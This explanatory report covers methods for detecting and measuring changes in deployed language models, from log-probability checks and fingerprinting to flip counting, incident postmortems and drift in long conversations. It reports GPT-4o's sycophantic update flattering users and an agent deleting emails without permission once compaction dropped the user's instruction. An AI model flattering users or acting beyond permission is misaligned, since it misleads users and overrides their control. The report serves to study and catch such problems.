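The proof covers temperatures approaching zero, but the monitoring runs at exactly zero, where many endpoints behave differently than the trend at low temperatures would predict. Chauvin calls this a mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. It doesn't undermine the benchmark results, which also come from temperature 0, but it makes the formula only a rough guide to how sensitive a live check will be.

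In the live trial, 53 of 93 candidate endpoints had at least one border input. Daily checks over 23 days found 8 changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two more changes, both to a DeepSeek model at other providers, may reflect a similar replacement.

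### Where the two live thresholds came from

In the hourly study, Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24 hours of readings with the 24 hours before. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and exceeded its own recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. Flagging every p-value below 5% would instead have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, because the study's 42.8 endpoint-years of tracking amount to about 375,000 hourly checks.

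The first condition's stated purpose is to prevent false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy, and the second's is to filter out shifts too small to care about. The thresholds are given without a derivation. If the noise followed a bell curve, 6 standard deviations would already have made false alarms negligible, so 12 is presumably a margin for noise that doesn't follow one. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. That is a large shift, so the live rule would probably have missed many of the changes that the method caught on TinyChange. Because both windows move forward every hour, the rule would also miss a slow change, as any rolling baseline can.

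The border-input study measured change by total variation distance, averaged over the prompts, and set its threshold at 0.5. This number comes from the theory. If a model used to pick each of two tokens half the time and now always picks the first, the distance is

½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5.

The threshold therefore marks the point at which a tie has collapsed, and the researchers could have chosen it before seeing any data. It fits uneven ties less well, since if the split was 70 to 30, a collapse onto the more common token gives a distance of only 0.3. If the ties are perfectly even, five collapses only bring the average to exactly 0.5. To exceed that, the model must also produce some tokens it didn't produce before, as a different model would. So this rule, too, is better suited to detecting replacements than slight retraining.

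With only three replies per prompt, chance alone can also produce what looks like a collapse. An unchanged model with an even tie will give the same token three times in a row on one prompt in four, and on all five prompts about once in 1,000 days. Across 53 such endpoints, that would happen about once every 19 days. The study avoided these false alarms by requiring the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This makes a chance alarm very unlikely but delays detection by four days. Unlike the 0.5 threshold, the four-day requirement doesn't follow from the theory.

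A derived threshold is easier to defend than one picked by eye, but this derivation concerns only whether the model has changed. A tripwire would have to be justified by how much harm a change would do, and neither study's threshold is related to that.

### Fixed prompts for every model

When an update breaks the tie at a border input, that input can't be used to detect the next update, so the tester may have to search for new ones. A border input for one model is also barely more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. The system makes 800 short requests every few hours, converts the replies into vectors that represent their meaning, and compares the two collections of vectors with a permutation test, accumulating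 evidence across rounds. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization in the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler prompts, which ask the model to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colors. Models have stable and distinctive preferences among these options. The test is meant to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. With 250 requests, costing between $0.003 and $0.048, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models studied closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

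By contrast, *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of longer texts, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. This takes far more output (the study generated 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model), but a difference in tone gives some idea of what has changed.

### Changed, but does it matter?

A very sensitive test will detect many changes that make no difference to users. In December 2025 Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about an open model served by Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another supplier's hardware. The alarm was correct, though the model's weights may well have been unchanged. In one of the 37 suspected changes in the log probability study, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial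 change in how the software converts tokens into text.

Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can also trigger these tests. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same, but adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the sampling was sometimes enough for the test to reject GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash. When they asked for lowercase answers or a particular format, the test rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. An auditor looking for fraud would count these as false alarms, but an operator might not, since one added line in a system prompt was among the causes of Claude Code's decline in 2026.

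The size of the statistic only modestly predicts how much a change matters. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in those differences (R² = 0.392). In one extreme case, Perplexity's version of a Llama model wrote incorrect code and a heavily quantized version wrote nonsense. The distance between them was large, although their accuracy was about equally poor.

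These tests would probably have detected the retrained GPT-4o of April 2025 if someone had run them through ChatGPT. They wouldn't have shown that the model flattered users, and OpenAI would have learned nothing new from an alarm because it knew it had released an update.

Chauvin and colleagues accept this limit and answer that log probability tracking is meant to run constantly and cheaply, and to trigger more thorough tests when it raises an alarm. This could greatly reduce the number of test questions. The invented assistant's 500 daily questions add up to 182,500 a year. The average endpoint in the log probability study had 0.86 suspected changes a year, so if the operator waited for an alarm before asking the 1,750 questions needed to tell 3% from a well-established 2%, a typical year would take fewer than 2,000 questions. Chauvin also wants providers to disclose even small changes,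 so that users can check whether their own applications still work.

The argument depends on the trigger catching most real changes without raising too many false alarms. A one-letter prompt can't reveal drift that appears in long conversations or comes from stored memories. It can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. An operator who relied on the trigger alone could miss all of these, so it makes more sense to cut back on the daily questions than to drop them.

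The check is too noisy on some endpoints. In November 2025, almost every round of Leshin and colleagues' monitoring raised an alarm about DeepInfra's version of the model Kimi K2, but none raised an alarm about the version hosted by Moonshot, the model's creator. If every alarm started a full round of questions, the check would save DeepInfra's customers nothing. They would first have to measure how much the endpoint normally varies and raise the threshold accordingly, which would make the check miss more small updates.

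After each alarm, the trigger needs a new baseline, or it will keep reporting the same change. The fuller test should keep the approved version as its baseline.

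## Measuring what an update changed

To tell whether a detected change made the system better or worse, the operator has to ask the old and new versions the same questions and score their answers. The best-known comparison of this kind dates from 2023, and the dispute over it shows how such tests can mislead.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI's API offered March and June versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions by giving them the same questions at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the randomness. The eight tasks included arithmetic, programming, an opinion survey and a medical licensing exam. The study recorded a main score for each task, such as accuracy, along with the length of the replies and the mismatch, which is the share of questions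 on which the two versions of a model gave different final answers.

In one task, the models were told to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as random guessing. GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version answered without the reasoning.

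For programming, Chen and colleagues submitted replies to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site, to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around it, which made the program invalid. Without the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. GPT-4's code had improved, but software that ran its replies directly would have broken.

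Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey changed. The study also compared two runs of the same version. Answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The study's first version tested only the 500 primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

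In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that people were mistaking a change in behavior for a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while its behavior is what it does with the prompt it gets. Models acquire their capabilities mostly in pretraining, a long and expensive first stage that companies don't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability.

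To test this on the prime-number task, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. On these numbers both versions were guessing, and the update only reversed the guess. In its written reasoning, the March version mostly listed a number's possible divisors and then stated that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

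The revised study, with its 500 composites, complicates this account. The March version scored 84% on the balanced set, where always answering "prime" would score only 50%. Since it got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. But it may have done little more than check the last digit. About 67% of composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so a model that rejected those and called every other number prime would also score 84%.

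Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the March version had no real skill at testing for primes. The June version did worse on the balanced set because it no longer made even the easy checks. When Chen and colleagues removed the request to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 8.6 points, so most of the original 33-point drop came from the June version not following that request. Nobody had shown that the June version couldn't make the same checks with a different prompt.

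For someone monitoring a deployed model, the drop is drift whether the model lost the capability or just stopped showing it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a change in behavior can break products built on an API, and that it is little comfort to users that the capability still exists. The distinction matters for the remedy, since a new prompt may restore a suppressed capability. It also matters for the choice of probes, because if "yes" is the right answer to every question, a change in the model's default guess will look like a change in skill.

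### Counting flips

On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Average accuracy doesn't show most of these changes because corrected answers offset newly wrong ones.

A flip is a question on which the outcome differs between two versions, and a negative flip goes from right to wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 80% to 82%:

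| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

The update fixed 60 answers and broke 40, for a net gain of 20 and a flip rate of 10% (100 of 1,000 questions). The 40 broken answers, or negative flips, make up 4% of all questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the 800 questions that the old version got right, which gives a negative flip rate of 5%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

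McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses the flips to judge whether average accuracy has changed. The 900 questions with the same outcome in both versions say nothing about which version is better. If the update made no difference on average, each flip would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.

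Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so this gain is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.046. An exact calculation of the coin-toss probability gives a p-value of 0.057, which is just short of significance, so the improvement is likely but unproven. Ignoring the pairing would make the evidence look much weaker, with a p-value of about 0.25.

McNemar's test can't show how many answers the update changed. If the update had fixed 300 answers and broken 300, the statistic would be zero, even though 60% of the answers had flipped. In its account of changes to prompts, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore measures "churn", the total amount of change, alongside the net difference in accuracy.

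A flip can also be a change between outcomes other than right and wrong. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose counting the requests on which a new version chooses differently among answering, declining, passing the case to a person and authorizing an action. This count would reveal an assistant that had begun approving refunds it used to refer to staff. It would miss changes in the content of answers, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness too.

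### Flips that come from chance

Some flips occur without any update. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs will give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. These chance flips inflate the flip rate. They are equally likely in either direction, so they don't bias McNemar's test, but they do make it less sensitive.

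The correction requires two runs of each version. If an update changes the probability of a correct answer from p to q, a run of the old version and a run of the new one differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two versions' own flip rates leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

Suppose two runs of the old version in the example above differ on 60 of the 1,000 questions, and two runs of the new version differ on 50. Chance then accounts for about 55 of the 100 flips. The remaining 45 could come from 45 answers that changed completely, or from 180 questions on which the chance of success moved by 50 percentage points. The same subtraction works for questions with more than two possible answers, and for GPT-3.5's opinions it gives 27% − 4.9%, or about 22%.

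Finding out which questions changed takes many more runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Cacioli borrowed a test from clinical psychology, where a change in a patient's score counts as reliable if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared these results with single answers at temperature 0. A quarter of the flips between single answers were on questions with no reliable change, and 42% of the reliably changed questions showed no flip. Some of this disagreement may come from the difference in temperature, since the repeated runs used 0.7.

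Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, avoided that problem by drawing the single answers from their repeated runs. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 replies. They counted a question as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. Comparing one random answer from each version produced 175 negative flips. Only 87 of these were on questions that had reliably worsened, and the comparison missed 115 of the 202 cases of reliable worsening. Flips from one run of each version are therefore a poor guide to what to repair.

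### What recent updates broke

In every comparison that Xu and Wu made, results reliably improved on some questions and reliably worsened on others. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for each of the two consecutive updates.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
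| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random 1,000 times, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false detections, so noise can't explain these figures. But they chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. A typical business's questions may be easier, and the results may change less often.

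Cacioli's results are similar. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3, doing reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Its accuracy fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 overall but less accurate in law. The evidence that Qwen 3 got worse on some questions is weaker, because randomly relabeling the versions could produce as many worsened questions.

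Format failures account for some of the largest apparent losses, as they did in 2023. Xu and Wu scored instruction-following twice, once strictly and once leniently, allowing for superficial formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the lenient score by 0.04. Out of 15,000 replies, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while replies that were wrong for other reasons rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. A person reading the replies might not have noticed any decline, but a program that needed the exact format would have failed more often.

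*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports format changes across seven Claude models in a manual test of 25 programming prompts. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python. Structured data outputs changed more than database or login code. The test shows what kinds of failure to look for, but three to five runs per prompt are too few to show how common they are. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge setting their pass thresholds by intuition.

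Invalid replies can also make an update look safer than it was. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that grade search results. Early Llama models often failed to produce a valid grade, which lowered the measured rate of newly broken answers, because an update can only break answers that were right before. The paper also found that going back to an older model can break more answers than the upgrade did. In the 1,000-question example, the upgrade broke 40 answers and fixed 60, so a rollback would break those 60 again.

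If operators could predict negative flips, they could send the affected questions to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on six model updates, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple math, while changes in probabilities more often helped on harder math and code. No sign worked best on every task, and several require access to a model's internals, so customers of a closed model still have to run the questions and count the flips.

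### Shifts in political answers

Political questions often have no agreed right answer, so researchers measure how far answers move and in which direction. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions about real regulatory changes, every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right and became more hedged, often when a new version came out. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models over Time* (2026) compared 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and also found the newer versions less left-leaning.

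*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured both the noise and the shifts, using the chat interfaces that ordinary users see. Twice a day for 30 days, five chatbot configurations rated the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini models and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev changed the question order each day but not between same-day runs. The same-day null test therefore understated the noise in comparisons across days.

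Three changes stood out from that noise. On September 27, 2026, Mistral renamed an option in its interface while moving the account to a new system. From that day, the average size of the scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5, confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and comments on the actions became almost three times as long. On six other days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data and wrote longer comments, which suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.

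The third change was harder to spot because only the model's judgments shifted. On five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, both settings of Opus 5 gave unusually neutral answers, for unknown reasons. The share of zero scores, normally at most 2.5%, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other. The length of the comments and the model's account of its own training data didn't change. Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast, but comparing all days before the release with all days after it also gave significant differences on 11 of 12 measures.

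### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and it then rolled the update back, which took around 24 hours. The whole episode, from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, lasted about five days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

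Expert testers gave the clearest warning before release, although some were more concerned with tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users.

The trial with real users missed the flattery because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between replies, and people often like agreeable answers. Those ratings had also helped train the update, so the trial partly measured what the model had already learned to maximize. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no more likely to reveal the problem.

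### Claude's serving bugs, August and September 2025

Three bugs in Anthropic's servers made Claude's replies worse without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users complained in early August, but the company couldn't easily tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent.

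The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Notes on the postmortem describe the routing as "sticky", so an affected user tended to keep getting poor replies while others saw nothing wrong. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, quotes a status notice that dates this bug from August 5 to September 4.

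On August 25, a faulty server setting began corrupting some replies, putting Thai or Chinese characters into English text and obvious errors into code. The faulty setting affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. A software change deployed the same day triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and caused errors in how the server chose tokens. InfoQ (2025) reports that these errors affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that the overlapping bugs produced "a confusing mix of reports" with no obvious single cause.

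### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Two of the three changes behind the decline of Claude Code also overlapped. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and restored it on April 7. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted from March 26 to April 10, and the limit on reply length lasted from April 16 to April 20.

In Anthropic's tests, the lower reasoning effort made Claude Code slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff and announced it in the product, but misjudged how much users would mind, and they then reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

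The reasoning bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions resumed after a long pause, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it. Another sign of the bug was that the servers stopped reusing stored computations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

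InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found a shift from researching before making changes toward editing straight away. Such an audit of users' records can't isolate the cause, since their tasks may also have changed, but it can help engineers decide what to investigate.

The limit on reply length passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only afterward, when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time.

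### Measures that would have caught them

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same sycophancy probes, such as messages from users who describe a reckless plan and ask for approval. A fixed judge could then have counted the replies that went from honest to flattering. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the shift, but it was obvious within days, so a few hundred probes would probably have been enough to detect it. The same judge could have scored replies from the user trial, which would have measured flattery separately from popularity. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases based on testers' judgments even when the metrics look good.

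An operator could catch a routing bug like Anthropic's early with far fewer questions by probing each group of servers separately. Suppose the invented assistant had the same fault, and misrouted requests failed 20% of the time instead of 2%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise only from 2% to 2.14%. Detecting that rise would take about 76,000 questions, or five months at 500 a day. Probing each group separately would take about 45 questions per group to distinguish a 20% failure rate from 2%.

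A program could have caught the corrupted replies without a judge by scanning English conversations for Thai or Chinese characters, which almost never belong there. Anthropic has since added such a check to its release tests. The best candidate for detecting the compiler bug is to compare replies to the same prompts across different kinds of chip. Log probability tracking might have missed the bug because it doesn't measure which token the server finally picks.

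Tests that resumed a Claude Code session after an hour's pause would have exposed the reasoning bug, and an alarm on the share of computations being reused might have caught it sooner. Before lowering the reasoning effort, the company needed to agree on a limit to how much quality it would give up for speed.

The limit on reply length called for a broader and large enough set of tasks, run on the full product. If it broke 6% of tasks and fixed 3%, a paired comparison would need about

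n = 2.8² × (0.06 + 0.03) / (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 780

tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the net loss of 3 points. Without pairing, and with accuracy near 80%, it would need about 2,800 tasks per version.

Anthropic has also promised more gradual releases. If some users get the new version while a randomly chosen group keeps the old one, the company can compare complaints from the two groups over the same days. Ordinary swings in feedback affect both groups, so they largely cancel out. This comparison would have made the early complaints about Claude Code easier to interpret. However, a comparison based on users' approval would still have favored the sycophantic GPT-4o.

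## Drift within a long conversation

A model can drift within a conversation while its weights stay the same, because the instructions at the start make up a shrinking share of its input. A system prompt that was nearly all of the input at first may be 1% of it an hour later. The rest is the exchange between the user and the model, and a model tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text.

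To measure this kind of drift, researchers give a model an instruction to follow or a persona to maintain, probe it at fixed turns as the conversation runs, and compare each later score with the first. It is best to run each probe on a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, because a probe left in the conversation would become part of the input for every later turn and could change the behavior being measured.

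### Eight rounds between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of one model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was the model under test. The tested copy might be told to always reply in French, for example, and the other to be joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the tested copy answer again.

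The benchmark has 100 system prompts, each with its own short program that scores answers from 0 to 1, so it needs no judge. For the instruction to reply in French, the score is a language detector's confidence that the reply is in French.

In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, the model followed its system prompt less as the conversation went on, with a significant decline within eight rounds. It also gradually began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. The model dates from 2023, so the size of the decline is weak evidence of how much current models drift.

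Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so weight given to new tokens leaves less for the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of it when the conversation reached 1,000 tokens in total and 2.5% at 4,000. They examined part of a smaller Llama model and found that the prompt's share instead stayed nearly flat during each reply and dropped sharply between turns.

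Li and colleagues then raised the share of attention going to the instructions by replacing it with the share to the power k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. This only weakly supports their explanation, which they call a hypothesis, because extra attention to the instructions would probably help regardless of what had caused the drift. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a causal experiment that points to the same cause. It also warns that attention is an unreliable guide to what a model uses, because some tokens attract a lot of attention without passing on anything specific.

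### Real coding sessions

Eight scripted rounds are very different from the hours-long sessions that some programmers have with an agent. For ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. To compare models, they copied one session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and gave the copies to 23 models from 10 organizations.

The main five probes ask the model about itself as a programmer, including whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies on a scale from 0, for an unhedged personal claim, to 3, for a typical assistant's answer. Drift is the score after meaningless filler minus the score after the real session. These are some of the results:

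| Model | After filler | After real session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how far it would drift. Ding and colleagues treat Opus 4.1's stability as an open question. Opus 4.1 may have been stable partly because it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall.

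Newer models differ from one another just as much. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra by 0.01.

Small samples can easily give misleading estimates of drift. With five replies per condition, Haiku 4.5's estimated drift was 0.80 based on one judge's scores and −0.20 based on another's. With 125 replies per condition, the estimates from the same two judges were 0.90 and 0.82. A separate experiment used 25 replies per condition and typically had 95% intervals of about ±0.4, which implies a minimum detectable drift of nearly 0.6 points.

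In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step of the session, and Sonnet 4.6 began to drift between the fifth step and the twenty-fifth. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then shrank slightly. Most of these tests used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, which could have hidden an effect of length, but drift also didn't grow in a rerun with the full history. These results differ from the steady decline in the 2024 study and from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which found coding conversations mostly stable and drift mainly in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

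### Why the control is filler

If a model behaves differently at turn 50 than at turn 1, the cause could be the length of the conversation or its content. An operator can separate the two by comparing the real session with filler that has the same length and turn structure but no meaningful content. Any difference in behavior between them must come from the content.

The measured drift depends heavily on the choice of control. In the larger set of sessions, Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points lower after a real session than with no earlier conversation, but only 0.20 points lower than after a long stretch of nonsense filler. About 0.48 points of the apparent drift therefore also occurred after filler alone.

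The remedy for drift depends on its cause. If the conversation's length causes it, shortening the history should help, whatever the history contains. If the content causes it, the operator can try restating the instructions or starting a new conversation.

Tests with filler can't identify which content matters, so Ding and colleagues also tried shuffling a real session and substituting an unrelated one. The model drifted about as much in both cases as it did after the original. Real working sessions in general seem to cause the drift, rather than anything that happened in a particular one. The drift was also limited to certain kinds of question. 21 of 22 models showed none on simple factual probes, such as 7 times 8 or the capital of France.

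### When the software compresses the conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears the limit, most coding tools have the model summarize the session, then replace the history with the summary. Programmers call this compaction, and it might seem to give the model a fresh start.

The evidence suggests that, on average, compaction makes little difference to this kind of drift. The 57 sessions included 169 compactions, and the mean change in drift score was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.019. That whole interval is within ±0.08, the range Ding and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat as no meaningful change.

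Compaction often removes rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those. Restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing rule explains much of the problem but not all.

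In broader tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. A separate program that copied the user's constraints and attached them to the summary kept more than 90%.

Stronger models also lose rules when a long conversation is compacted, meaning that earlier messages are replaced with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

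For the two models with the longest context limits, compacting the conversation into a summary earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule given in conversation may exist nowhere else. An operator who monitors only task success could easily miss the loss of such a rule. A simple safeguard is to check every summary for the rules that still apply.

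### Where conversations settle

The other party to a conversation also affects where it goes. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tracked how the embeddings changed. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the states that many physical systems settle into.

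The score they use to show that the regions are separate is weak evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by one model's own spread, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance equals

spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between the two centers,

so the score can never be below 1. Two groups with the same center and the same spread would score 2. The models scored from 1.5 to 4.1, and only Gemini Flash was far above 2. The plotted paths are more convincing, because they ended in similar places when the researchers repeated some debates with new random seeds.

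When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model had moved along a line from its own usual endpoint (0) to its partner's (1). GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku only to 0.27. Haiku's partners also started commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. Much of the movement was in other directions, so the final replies were not simply a blend of the two models' styles.

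Many tests of long conversations use a second model to play the user. Such a test measures how the two models behave together, so replacing the simulated user could change the result even if the tested model hasn't changed. To compare results over time, an operator should keep both the simulated user and the judge fixed.

### The same test two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT responds to delusions and conspiracy theories. Kimi K2, an open model, simulated a troubled or suggestible user in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Graders scored every reply for four harmful behaviors, including flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, including disagreement and suggesting outside help.

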